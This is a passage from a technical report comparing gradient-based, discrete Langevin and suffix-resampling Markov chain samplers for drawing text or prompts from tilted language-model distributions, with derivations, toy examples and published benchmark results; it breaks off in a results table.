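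Rhodes and Gutmann (2022), in *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, point out that Gibbs-with-Gradients changes only one variable at a time and that its linear estimate ignores interactions between variables. The samplers they designed to address these limits outperformed Gibbs-with-Gradients on a range of problems.

### Choosing the position first

Wu and Hilton use a simpler proposal for prompt distributions with independent tokens. The chain chooses a position i uniformly at random, and then draws the new token v with probability proportional to

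pᵢ(v) exp(g(v)/T)

where g(v) is short for gᵢ(v). The first factor favours tokens that are common at that position under the prompt distribution, and the second favours tokens that should raise the score according to the gradient. Let N(x) be the sum of this expression over the whole vocabulary, and let g'(v) be the derivative for the same position computed at x' instead of x. The probabilities of the proposed move and its reversal are

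φ(x'|x) = pᵢ(v) exp(g(v)/T) / (k N(x))

φ(x|x') = pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(g'(xᵢ)/T) / (k N(x'))

The ratio of target probabilities is pᵢ(v)/pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp((s(x') − s(x))/T). When we multiply this by φ(x|x')/φ(x'|x), each of pᵢ(v), pᵢ(xᵢ) and k appears once above the line and once below, so they all cancel:

r = exp((s(x') − s(x) + g'(xᵢ) − g(v))/T) × N(x)/N(x')

Suppose the score is linear in position i while the other tokens stay fixed. Then each token v adds a fixed amount a(v) to the score, and the derivative is a(v) at both x and x'. The true change s(x') − s(x) is a(v) − a(xᵢ), so the exponent is zero. N(x) and N(x') are also equal, so r = 1 and the chain accepts every proposal. The proposal is proportional to pᵢ(v) exp(a(v)/T), which is the exact conditional distribution of token i under the tilted distribution, so the move is a Gibbs step. It takes one forward and one backward pass instead of 48,262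 runs.

This proposal uses the full weight h(t) = t, whereas Gibbs-with-Gradients halves the estimated change. The full weight is too strong when a chain compares neighbours across all positions, but here the chain fixes the position first. The candidates at that position are the same whether the chain is at x or x', so with exact scores, Z(x)/Z(x') is exactly t and cancels the excess. If the exponent were halved, r would become √t, and the chain would reject some moves to less probable prompts that a Gibbs step accepts.

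As with frequency-weighted swaps, p drops out of the acceptance ratio in this way only if it draws its tokens independently.

### The matching pair with a gradient

In the earlier example of two words that have to match, the score divided by T is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Let x₁(w) and x₂(w) be the one-hot entries for word w at the two positions. One way to write the score is

s(x) = 10T × Σ_w x₁(w) x₂(w)

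This is linear in each word when the other stays fixed, so the gradient is exact. At "cat cat", the derivative for the second position is 10T for "cat" and 0 for every other word. Wu and Hilton's proposal therefore behaves like the Gibbs step. It moves away from a matching pair 4.3% of the time and reaches a different one after about 47 steps on average. Even if a backward pass takes as much computing as two forward passes, those steps take the equivalent of about 140 evaluations, compared with 47,000 for the Gibbs step and 23,000 for the uniform swap.

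Gibbs-with-Gradients takes longer, at about 200 steps. A mismatch such as "cat dog" has two neighbours with large proposal weights, "cat cat" and "dog dog", while "cat cat" has none. Z is therefore about 170 times as large at the mismatch as at the match, and the chain accepts only 0.6% of its attempts to leave the match. Zanella's efficiency result assumes that neighbouring states do not differ in this way.

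The gradient also depends on how the score behaves between real tokens, where no text exists to constrain it. Suppose the network squares the sum:

s(x) = 10T × (Σ_w x₁(w) x₂(w))²

Every real prompt has the same score as before, because the sum is always 0 or 1. But the derivative for "cat" at "cat cat" is now 20T, and at any mismatch all the derivatives are zero. Estimated from the gradient, leaving a match lowers the score by 20T, but going back doesn't raise it at all. The true difference is 10T in both directions.

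| Proposal | Chance of leaving a matching pair, per step | Average steps before a different matching pair | Model passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform swap | 0.0045% | 23,000 | 1 forward |
| Gibbs step | 4.3% | 47 | 1,000 forward |
| Wu and Hilton's proposal | 4.3% | 47 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gibbs-with-Gradients | 0.59% | 200 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Wu and Hilton's proposal, squared score | 0.0002% | 500,000 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

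With the squared score, Wu and Hilton's chain still has the right long-run distribution but is about 22 times slower than blind swapping. It hardly ever proposes to leave a match, and it accepts the new matches it finds less than 5% of the time. Grathwohl and colleagues note that many continuous functions can represent the same discrete distribution, and recommend the one whose gradient changes most slowly. This choice isn't available for a trained transformer unless someone rewrites or retrains the network.

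### Why the estimate fails in a transformer

A gradient is accurate for small changes, but a swap always covers the full distance from one token's embedding to another's. Let δ be the difference between the two embeddings. The error of the linear estimate is

true change − estimated change = ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error for activation patching, in which researchers replace one internal activation of a model with its value from another input and measure the change in output. Attribution patching is the gradient estimate of the same change. A token swap is the special case in which the replaced activation is the embedding at one position, so the formula carries over directly.

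In language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the replaced activation, not from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. This is a problem for token swaps because every layer of the model comes after the embedding.

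Attention is one likely source of error in the gradient's estimates. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the input barely move that weight, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a different token might redirect the head entirely. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 models with and without layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout a transformer, and concluded that the errors probably come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the network.

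Computing ½ δᵀHδ would remove the leading error. Zhang and Wang do this with a method that takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and a version in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. But a proposal needs the correction for every candidate token. These corrections could be found by computing all of H for the chosen position, which would take 512 such calculations in Wu and Hilton's models, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. That is still far less compute than 48,262 model runs, but it gives up most of the advantage of a single backward pass.

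Errors in the gradient matter more at lower temperatures. For this sampler, Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature T separately for each model and prompt distribution and settled on values between 0.67 and 3.34. If the gradient overestimates a token's effect by 2 logits, the proposal gives that token 20 times too much weight at the lowest of these temperatures, but only 1.8 times too much at the highest. The chain is most useful at low temperatures because they make rare behaviours common, so that is where the gradient has to be most accurate. The gradient may also be less accurate for larger models. Wu and Hilton believe that these are harder to approximate as linear functions, which would explain why a method built entirely on average linear effects did better than the Markov chain on their smaller models but worse on their larger ones.

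### How well gradients predict real swaps

Cardoso and colleagues tested real token swaps in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. Their score was the strength of a single direction in the model's internal activity, because such directions often correspond to a recognisable feature of text. For 50 of these directions, they took prompts saved from earlier searches and tried 64 swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates.

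The swaps that raised the score were spread almost evenly over these 1,024 ranks, so a better rank barely improved the chance of success. The top ranks did contain a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient occasionally ranked very good tokens near the top. When the researchers drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common at better ranks. The gradient therefore roughly separates promising tokens from poor ones, but it orders the promising ones badly.

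A further 64 swaps, drawn from the model's own next-token predictions, revealed a systematic error in the gradient ranking. Many of the successful swaps ranked among the worst, and most of the tokens at those ranks were punctuation or formatting. A chain would seldom propose these tokens even where the target gives them high probability, and by detailed balance it would also seldom leave them. It could run for a long time without a particular comma and then keep it for just as long, so an average over a short run would get the comma's frequency wrong.

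Other recent measurements concern internal activations, and they vary widely:

- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports median errors of 0.05% to 3.8% per model for replacing a model's whole internal state at the point where the output is read. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a function that limits their size.
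- *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the internal state of one token at a time in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median effect was within about 10% of the estimate, among the quarter of states with the largest effects.

The two favourable results involve easier changes than a token swap. In one, little of the network remains after the output is read, and in the other, a state is shrunk rather than replaced with another token's. A median can also hide large errors for individual tokens, and a proposal with exponential weights is sensitive to those errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do estimate the effect of replacing a token's embedding, which they use to divide a reward among the tokens of an answer. They say such estimates can be noisy or imprecise, and they got better results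 using only the estimates' size than using both size and sign.

A researcher can check the gradient's estimates for a particular model and score by running the model on every candidate token at one position and comparing the true changes in score with the estimates. This takes as many runs as a Gibbs step, but a random sample of a few hundred candidates would be enough to reveal a poor correlation.

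If the gradient is unreliable, the chain can depend on it less. Multiplying g(v) in the proposal by a number between 0 and 1 moves it from Wu and Hilton's version towards a plain frequency-weighted swap, and the acceptance test adjusts accordingly. The chain can also choose at random, before each step, between a gradient proposal and one that ignores the gradient. Both have the same target, so the mixture does too. In the example with the squared score, making half the steps uniform swaps cuts the average wait for a new matching pair from about 500,000 steps to about 44,000. When the gradient is exact, this mixture lengthens the wait by about half, from 47 steps to about 71.

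## Changing many tokens at once with discrete Langevin proposals

One gradient gives an estimate of the effect of swapping in any token at any position. A single-token proposal uses these estimates to change one token, then computes a new gradient. A discrete Langevin proposal instead uses them to redraw all k positions in one step. It adapts Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample in continuous spaces.

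### From continuous steps to tokens

Let f(x) again be log π(x) without its normalising constant. In a continuous space, a Langevin step is

x' = x + (α/2)∇f(x) + √α ξ

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and α is the step size. The gradient moves the chain towards higher probability, and the noise keeps it from settling on the nearest peak. Applied to the one-hot grid of a prompt, this step would almost always end at a blend of tokens that corresponds to no text.

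Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, start from the fact that the step draws x' from a bell curve with centre x + (α/2)∇f(x) and variance α. The height of this curve can be computed at any point, including the points that represent real texts. Restricting the curve to those points and rescaling it gives a proposal over texts:

φ(x'|x) ∝ exp(−‖x' − x − (α/2)∇f(x)‖² / (2α))

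Expanding the square produces three terms. One of them depends only on x and cancels when the proposal is normalised, which leaves

φ(x'|x) ∝ exp(½ ∇f(x)·(x' − x) − ‖x' − x‖²/(2α))

Both remaining terms are sums over positions, so the proposal is a product of k separate distributions. The squared distance between the one-hot vectors of two different tokens is always 2. Position i therefore receives token v with probability proportional to

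exp((gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(xᵢ))/2 − 1/α) if v differs from xᵢ, and 1 if v = xᵢ

where gᵢ(v) is now the derivative of f, not of the score alone. This is one softmax per position. Normalising it takes k|V| terms, whereas a general distribution over texts would need |V|ᵏ. The halved gradient estimate is the same as in Gibbs-with-Gradients, and 1/α is a penalty for each token that changes. Rhodes and Gutmann found the same proposal independently.

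The acceptance ratio multiplies the corrections for all positions:

r = exp(f(x') − f(x)) × Πᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ|x')/φᵢ(x'ᵢ|x)

Each step needs one new forward and backward pass, as for a single-token gradient move.

### What the step size controls

The step size α determines how many tokens change at once. Suppose the gradient is flat, so that it favors no token over another, and the prompt has 21 tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary of 48,262. With α = 0.05, the proposal changes one token about every 480 steps. With α = 0.073 it changes about one token per step, and with α = 0.093 about half the prompt. The useful range is this narrow because the penalty on a change has to offset the number of alternative tokens. Step sizes do not carry over from smaller vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.2 for one model of binary pixels, but with this vocabulary that value would replace 99.7% of the tokens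 at every step.

Large steps fail because the gradient estimates the effect of each swap as if the other tokens stayed the same. If ten tokens change together, the estimate omits the interactions among all 45 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty in the pixel model, the acceptance rate fell from 51% to 0.005%.

The step size can also differ between positions without making the proposal harder to compute. This helps when f is much more sensitive to some positions than others. In an extreme two-variable example, no single step size worked, but a separate step size for each variable let the chain mix quickly.

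### What goes wrong without the acceptance test

Zhang and colleagues also analyse the chain that accepts every proposal. If f is quadratic, this chain satisfies detailed balance, but with respect to the wrong distribution:

π_α(x) ∝ π(x) Z_α(x)

The sum Z_α(x) normalises the proposal at x. It is large when x has many neighbours with high proposal weights, so the chain visits such texts too often. As α shrinks, Z_α(x) approaches 1 everywhere and the error disappears. The bound on the error is proportional to exp(−1/(2α)).

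When f is not quadratic, the bound has another term, which grows with the distance between the gradient and a linear function and does not vanish as α shrinks. The paper's example is a single variable that equals −1 or 1, with f(x) = 2ε sin(πx/2). The derivative is zero at both values for any ε, so the uncorrected chain spends half its time at each, even though 1 should be about 55 times as common as −1 when ε = 1.

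Smaller steps also slow mixing, because the chain takes them only by staying in place more often. Du and colleagues prove that, for quadratic f, the uncorrected chain's mixing time grows at least as fast as exp(c/(2α)), where c is the smallest distance between two states. For variables that are 0 or 1, c equals 1, so each halving of the error bound roughly doubles the minimum mixing time.

*Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms* (Gissler, Saremi and Bach, 2026) partly fixes the uncorrected chain for binary variables by replacing the gradient with a quantity computed from the exact change in f when each variable flips. If the variables interact weakly enough, the long-run error then goes to zero with the step size. The paper's guarantee on speed is no better than that for Gibbs sampling, although in its experiments the chain was often faster at moderate step sizes. For a 21-token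 prompt, computing the equivalent exact changes would take about a million model runs per step, so correcting the chain with the acceptance test takes much less computation.

### Experiments outside language models and in BERT

The proposal works well when interactions are simple. On an Ising model of 25 binary variables, Zhang and colleagues' corrected chain changed six variables per step on average and accepted 52% of its proposals. A version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that makes up to six changes in sequence accepted 43% and took six times as much computation.

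Their experiments on deep networks show how much the acceptance test can matter. They used each sampler to train networks that assign probabilities to images, then compared the log-likelihood of held-out images. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the log-likelihood was −91.1 with the corrected chain, −94.7 with Gibbs-with-Gradients and −145.7 with the uncorrected chain. On the MNIST digits, the three were within about two units of each other, so an uncorrected chain can look adequate on one target and fail on a similar one.

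Zhang and colleagues also used BERT to fill in blanks in text. They hid 25% of the words in 20 sentences, sampled 25 completions of each with 50 steps per chain, and kept the five most probable. Repetition, measured by self-BLEU (the overlap among a method's own outputs), was 72.6 for the corrected chain, 82.0 for Gibbs-with-Gradients and 86.8 for Gibbs sampling. Overlap with real text, a rough measure of quality, was also slightly lower for the corrected chain, at 21.9 against 22.8 and 23.8. They say its output is more varied because several words often have to change together for a sentence to still make sense. But the experiment did not measure whether completions appeared in the right proportions, and a chain still far from its target can also produce varied text.

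### Two positions that move independently

The proposal can change two tokens in one step, but it cannot coordinate the changes. In the earlier example, two words have to match, there are 1,000 possible words, and s/T = 10 for a match. At "cat dog", changing only the first word to "dog" or only the second to "cat" would produce a match. If both positions are redrawn at once from their exact conditional distributions, each of these changes happens with probability 95.7%. Both happen 91.5% of the time, which gives "dog cat", still a mismatch, and the next step will probably swap the words back.

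Halving the gradient and penalising changes makes such swaps rarer. With α = 0.3, the discrete Langevin proposal is still 2.6 times as likely to swap the two words as to produce either match. With α = 0.14, a match is 17 times as likely as a swap, but larger moves are rare. The following figures are for the version of the score that is linear in each word, so the gradient is exact for a single change.

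| Step size α | Average steps before a different matching pair, with the acceptance test | Share of time on matching pairs, without the test (target: 95.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,130 | 95.2% |
| 0.14 | 380 | 86.0% |
| 0.30 | 3,050 | 1.9% |

Even at the best step size, the corrected chain needs about twice as many steps as Gibbs-with-Gradients, which took 200, and about eight times as many as Wu and Hilton's proposal, which took 47. Without the test, the fastest of these step sizes already gives a visibly wrong distribution, and at α = 0.3 the chain spends nearly all its time on mismatches.

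The level set target allows only matching pairs, so a single-token chain can never leave "cat cat". A discrete Langevin proposal can move from any text to any other with positive probability, which makes the chain irreducible. With a large step size and a flat gradient, it proposes another matching pair about once in 1,000 steps, and the chain always accepts it. Two independent draws must agree for this to happen, so with 48,262 equally likely words it would take about 48,000 steps. If three words had to match, it would take about two billion.

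A better proposal would coordinate changes across positions. In a continuous space, the sampler can easily do this by replacing the squared distance in the penalty with one that penalises coordinated changes less. Rhodes and Gutmann show that the same change fails for discrete variables because the positions are no longer independent, so normalising the proposal again requires, in general, a sum over all |V|ᵏ texts.

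They get around this by adding random auxiliary variables. At each step, the sampler draws Gaussian noise that depends on the current state, designed so that the interaction terms in the proposal cancel. Given the noise, the positions are independent and easy to draw, but their changes are correlated overall because they share the noise. The method needs a matrix of the interactions between every pair of variables, which the sampler estimates during burn-in. For 21 one-hot tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary, this matrix would have about a trillion entries. Representing each token by its 512-number embedding would reduce that to about 116 million.

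The correlated version did best on strongly correlated test distributions, but it was less dependable when the model included a neural network. Rhodes and Gutmann used each sampler to help recover known interactions in a model that also contained a convolutional network. With the least computation, the error was 0.13 for the plain discrete Langevin proposal, 0.73 for Gibbs-with-Gradients and 3.2 for the correlated version. With four times as much computation, all three errors were between 0.112 and 0.114. They recommend running Gibbs-with-Gradients alongside the newer samplers on any new problem, because it has no step size to tune.

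### Samplers that leave the space of texts

Before discrete Langevin proposals were applied to language models, several groups had sampled text by using gradients to move through a continuous space and then converting the result to tokens. They wanted fluent text that met a condition, such as a positive tone. Their target had the form of the tilted distribution, with a language model as p and a score for the condition. Du and colleagues argue that three of these samplers do not sample faithfully from that target.

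COLD, which Lianhui Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs Langevin dynamics on blends of tokens. It then converts the result to text, using only tokens that the language model ranks among the most likely. A continuous chain samples in proportion to volume, so how often it ends near a given text depends on f throughout the surrounding region, where there is no text, as well as at the text itself. The chain can therefore end near two equally probable texts at very different rates. If f does not fall off far from the real tokens, the total volume may be infinite, and the chain can drift away without limit.

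MuCoLa, by Sachin Kumar and colleagues (2022), takes a Langevin step in the space of embeddings and then moves each position to the nearest real token. It visits only real texts, but it evaluates only the gradient there, never f itself. Du and colleagues point out that the gradients at a set of separate points do not determine the differences in f between them. Two different target distributions can have the same gradient at every text, as in the sine example above, and MuCoLa then behaves identically on both.

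An acceptance test would correct MuCoLa if we could compute the proposal probabilities. The probability of proposing a token is the probability that the noisy step lands closer to that token's embedding than to any other. Computing it requires integrating a Gaussian over the token's Voronoi cell, an irregular region in a space with around a thousand dimensions. Du and colleagues found that existing approximation methods barely scale beyond 100 dimensions.

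Afra Amini, Li Du and Ryan Cotterell encountered the same integral in 2023 with Structured Voronoi Sampling (SVS). SVS spreads each text's probability over its Voronoi cell and moves through the cells with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin dynamics that follows a smooth path for longer before drawing new noise. Each cell needs a correction for its size, but SVS assumes all cells are the same size. This is true for symmetric binary variables but not for the embeddings of a real language model.

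To measure the gap, Du and colleagues built a toy language model whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. It is a small Ising model with five tokens in a ring, each −1 or +1, and neighbouring tokens tend to agree. They computed MuCoLa's long-run distribution from its exact transition probabilities and estimated COLD's from a million samples. COLD's total variation distance from the target was large. MuCoLa came close to the target for some step sizes but did not reach it for any. SVS was correct on this model, as expected from its symmetry, and converged fastest.

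They saw the same bias in GPT-2, where computing the exact distribution is infeasible. They drew 2,000 texts directly from the model and computed their average log-probability. The chains with an acceptance test soon settled at this average, while MuCoLa's chains approached it at first and then levelled off at a different value. A persistent mismatch is good evidence that a chain is converging to a different distribution, though a matching average does not prove that it has converged.

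A sampler that does not draw accurately from its target distribution can still help find examples of a rare behaviour, since anyone can run the model on a prompt and check whether the behaviour occurs. But its samples cannot be used to estimate probabilities, just as with a masked-model chain that skips the acceptance test.

### Faithful samplers for language models

Du and colleagues avoid the integral in the same way as Zhang and colleagues, by computing the height of the bell curve at each token's embedding instead of its volume over a cell. They work with embeddings, not one-hot vectors, so the penalty is smaller for tokens with similar embeddings. In GPT-2, the ordinary squared distance led to low acceptance rates, because large differences in a few of the embedding's coordinates dominated it. They therefore use a general p-norm, which sums the p-th powers of the coordinate differences,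 and call the sampler p-NCG:

φ(x'|x) ∝ exp(½ ∇f(x)·(x' − x) − ‖x' − x‖ₚᵖ/(2α))

Here p is the exponent of the norm, not the prompt distribution. As before, the proposal uses a separate softmax for each position, and the acceptance test ensures that the chain samples from the target distribution in the long run.

Their other sampler, Gibbs with Langevin or GwL, is the single-token proposal that excludes the current token. It picks a position at random and uses the full gradient estimate, like Wu and Hilton's proposal, but adds the distance penalty:

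exp(∇ᵢf(x)·(x'ᵢ − xᵢ) − ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚᵖ/α)

The penalty keeps the chain from rejecting nearly every proposal, since estimates for distant tokens are very poor. Du and colleagues also tried Gibbs-with-Gradients, which has no such penalty, and reported an acceptance rate near zero, whereas Grathwohl and colleagues had obtained just over 70% with it on a small recurrent network.

p-NCG and GwL suit different stages of a run. Starting from random tokens, p-NCG changed several positions at once, and the chain accepted a reasonable share of these moves. Once sentences had begun to form, it proposed at most one change per step, and about 15% of the time it proposed none. The hybrid sampler therefore starts with p-NCG and switches to GwL when the chain begins to converge. For fluent text, changing many tokens at once mostly shortens the burn-in. It does much less to move the chain from one fluent text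 to another, which a study of rare prompts needs when different kinds of prompt trigger the behaviour.

Du and colleagues tested the samplers by generating restaurant descriptions with a GPT-2 model trained on such text. Each description had to match one of seven types of food, such as Italian or Japanese. The target was the model's probability multiplied by a power of a classifier's probability for the requested type. In this report's terms, the score is the classifier's log-probability, and the power of 1.25 used for p-NCG corresponds to T = 0.8. Each method generated 140 texts of 20 tokens, and a separate classifier judged whether they matched the request. Lower perplexity means that the language model assigns the text a higher probability, which serves as a measure of fluency.

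| Method | Texts of the requested type | Perplexity | Share of three-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.1 | 67% |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 65% |
| MuCoLa | 50–60% | 33.1 | 51% |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 49% |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 78% |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 68% |

FUDGE generates text from left to right rather than with a Markov chain, and at each token it uses a classifier to predict whether the finished text will meet the request.

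The faithful samplers did best on both control and fluency, but faithfulness may not fully explain this. The classifier's power was 2.0 for MuCoLa and 1.5 for SVS, so the methods had different targets as well as different errors. A higher success rate also does not show that a sampler produces outputs in the right proportions. The task is also far easier than sampling rare prompts, because uncontrolled GPT-2 already produced the requested type 12% of the time and the samplers had to make it only about eight times as common. A behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ would have to become close to a million times as common.

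### Scores without a gradient

Some scores have no usable gradient. The length of a response in tokens is a whole number, and a model behind a commercial interface may return text without giving access to its weights. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation*, replace the gradient with differences in f between neighbouring states. For unordered categories such as tokens, the natural version of this Newton proposal measures the exact effect of each single swap:

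exp((f(x with v at i) − f(x))/2 − 1/α) if v differs from xᵢ, and 1 if v = xᵢ

All positions still change at once and independently. The differences equal the gradient of the continuous extension of f that is linear in each variable, so the proposal does not depend on how a network behaves between real tokens. In the matching-pair example, squaring the score's internal sum made the gradient badly misleading, but it would not affect this proposal. The differences still ignore interactions between tokens that change together.

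This accuracy requires a separate evaluation for each possible token at each position, so the method is practical only when each position has few options. If an experimenter varied ten slots in a template, with 20 possible words for each, a step would take 190 new evaluations, one for each of the 19 alternatives in each slot.

Xiang and colleagues ran experiments of about this size. In one, a sampler using the Newton proposal chose which of 15 facilities to open for 64 customers. It changed 5.3 choices per step on average and accepted 62.4% of its proposals, compared with 35% for a locally balanced proposal that made one change at a time. In another, it selected sentences to summarise news documents of about 30 sentences each. A run of 1,000 steps was equivalent to 57 independent samples and took 6.7 seconds, while Gibbs sampling gave 15 in 1.0 second. The Newton proposal was thus almost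 four times as efficient per step but only about half as efficient per second. Its summaries scored slightly higher on overlap with human summaries, at 8.85 against 8.31.

### Step-size schedules and recent work on text

In the summarisation task, Xiang and colleagues reduced the step size α exponentially during each run, so the chain made large changes early and small ones later. A schedule set in advance does not bias a corrected chain, because every step leaves the target distribution unchanged whatever its α. But if α becomes very small, the chain almost stops moving, which suits a search for one good answer better than sampling. Adjusting α in response to the chain's history can introduce bias, so the safe procedure is to tune it during burn-in and then fix it. Rhodes and Gutmann tuned their step size to maximise the average distance between successive states.

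*Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) combines the discrete Langevin proposal with parallel tempering, which runs several chains at different temperatures and swaps states between them. Chains at high temperatures move easily between separate groups of probable states, and the swaps pass states from these chains to colder ones. This addresses a weakness that no step size removes, because a gradient describes only texts near the current one.

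*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) alternates between two steps. The first makes one discrete Langevin-type move from the current text towards a higher score, without regard to fluency. In the second, the language model rewrites the text from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from those the move suggested. The resulting text met the required conditions more often than text from earlier methods, with similar or better fluency, and took about half the time to generate.

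However, the algorithm is not a faithful sampler, because the Langevin move has no acceptance test, the model always picks the highest-ranked token rather than sampling one, and the algorithm returns the best text it has found. These are not drawbacks for writing good responses, which is what Pynadath and Zhang designed it to do. Used on prompts, it could supply examples of a rare behaviour or starting points for a chain, but not samples with known weights.

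Similar moves have appeared in discrete diffusion models, which generate data by repeatedly revising a whole sequence of tokens. The proposal in *Discrete-Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (2026) favours tokens that fit a given measurement, are probable under the diffusion model and stay close to the current sequence. The measurement corresponds to the score, and the diffusion model corresponds to p. The sampler uses one gradient of the full sequence for every position but then draws all the tokens independently, so it too cannot directly make two tokens consistent with each other.

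## Proposing rewrites with a language model

A discrete Langevin proposal can change many tokens at once, but it draws each of them independently. A language model samples each token conditional on the ones before it, so it can replace a whole passage with coherent text, and it needs no gradient of the score. The difficulty is that the acceptance ratio includes the probability of proposing the old text from the new one. That probability cancels when the model that defines p rewrites the end of the text, but generally not when a model rewrites the middle or the whole.

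### Suffix resampling

*Suffix resampling* keeps the text before a random cut and samples the rest again from a language model. Suppose p is a language model and the current text x has n tokens, counting the end-of-text token. One step goes as follows.

1. Draw a position i uniformly from 1 to n.
2. Keep the tokens before position i and delete the others.
3. Let p continue from the kept tokens until it produces an end-of-text token. The result is a new text x' with n' tokens.
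4. Compute s(x') and accept or reject x'.

If i is 1, the model writes an entirely new text. The chain can therefore propose any text from any other in a single step.

The method comes from transition path sampling, which physicists and chemists developed to study rare events in molecules, such as chemical reactions. Each state of the Markov chain is a whole simulated trajectory. In a "shooting" move, the sampler picks a moment in the trajectory and reruns the random dynamics from there. Dorman and colleagues apply this to text by treating the language model as the random dynamics and each token as one time step.

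### Why the language-model terms cancel

Let a be the kept tokens, b the old suffix and b' the new one. A language model multiplies conditional probabilities from left to right, so p(x) = p(a)p(b|a) and p(x') = p(a)p(b'|a). For the tilted distribution, the ratio of target probabilities is

π(x')/π(x) = p(b'|a)/p(b|a) × exp((s(x') − s(x))/T)

The step chooses position i with probability 1/n and then writes b' with probability p(b'|a). To undo it, the chain would have to choose the same position in x', with probability 1/n', and write b with probability p(b|a). The correction for the proposal is therefore

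p(b|a)/p(b'|a) × n/n'

Multiplying the two lines removes every language-model term:

r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × n/n'

Several cuts could have produced the same x' when the new suffix begins with the same tokens as the old one. The formula is still correct because detailed balance holds for each cut separately, and therefore for their sum.

The length factor compensates for the choice of cut. A given cut is half as likely to be chosen in a text of 40 tokens as in one of 20, so when a rewrite doubles the length, the chain is half as likely to choose the cut needed to reverse it. If the scores are equal, the chain accepts such a rewrite half the time and always accepts its reversal. Without the factor, the chain would favour long texts, as with the uncorrected insertions described earlier. The length must include the end-of-text token, because otherwise a model that stopped immediately after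 the cut would leave no position from which to reverse the move.

The chain never has to compute p. As Faria and Smith (2025) note in *Sample, Don't Search*, it only needs a model that can continue a given beginning, so it also works through a commercial interface that returns text without probabilities. A collection of recorded conversations isn't enough, because it contains few or no alternative endings for any particular beginning.

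Single-token edits lack this advantage because they also change the probability of the words that follow. With suffix resampling, the acceptance ratio in the chain that Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran over questions would simplify to the probability that the new question produces the answer, divided by the same probability for the old question, times n/n'.

### Suffix resampling on the level set target

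If every text has the same length, the chain accepts a rewrite exactly when its score is at least L. If lengths vary, the rewrite must still score at least L, and the chain then accepts it with probability n/n', or always if it is shorter than the current text.

In the earlier example, two words drawn from 1,000 have to match. Half of all cuts fall before the first word and replace both words, and one in 1,000 of the new pairs match. So on the level set target, the chain takes about 2,000 steps to reach a different matching pair, while single-token swaps never reach one. On the tilted distribution, the chain takes about 1,900 steps, compared with 23,000 for uniform swaps. Both methods use one score evaluation per step.

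This example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that changing an early token means redrawing every token after it. A cut before the first token redraws the whole prompt from p, so it reaches the level set only as often as plain sampling does. The chain does better only when the kept tokens already contain part of what makes the score high. Suppose a behaviour requires an unusual opening and an unusual ending, each of which occurs independently once in 1,000 prompts. Plain sampling finds both together once in a million draws. A chain that already has a triggering prompt can replace the ending with another suitable one about once in 1,000 attempts, but replacing the opening also redraws the ending, so it succeeds only once in a million attempts.

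### Experiments on translations and answers

The two main tests of suffix resampling in language models used it to sample outputs for a fixed input. The algebra is the same for prompts because it requires only that p generate tokens from left to right. In a chain over prompts, p generates the prompt, and the model under study processes it to produce the score.

In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the method to sample varied, high-quality translations. They scored translations with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. They tested two seven-billion-parameter models on translation between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions. For each source text, they compared a chain of 128 steps with 128 independent samples, judging the results with a second metric that the chain did not use. The chain gave a better trade-off between quality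 and variety in six of the eight combinations of model and direction.

They also compared proposals by generating 25,000 candidates of each kind for one example translation. About half of the rewritten suffixes scored higher than the original. Single-token changes almost always scored lower, even when the chain drew the token from its conditional distribution under the target.

However, their main target was exp(s(x)/T) without the factor p(x), so the language-model terms did not cancel, and the acceptance ratio still contained the old suffix's probability divided by the new one's. This favours rewrites that the model would seldom produce. Such a target also gives some weight to every string, however garbled. Because they clamped the scores to a finite range, the total weight is infinite unless something limits the strings' length. A chain for rare prompts avoids this problem because its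 target includes p. In a preliminary comparison for English and Russian, adding p to the target gave similar quality and slightly less variety.

Faria and Smith use the tilted distribution itself. Their p is a language model's distribution over answers to a question, and their score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In their broader experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model produced 1,024 answers to each question in five benchmarks covering mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following. They then chose the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the one most similar to the others.

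| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Suffix resampling | 67.1% |
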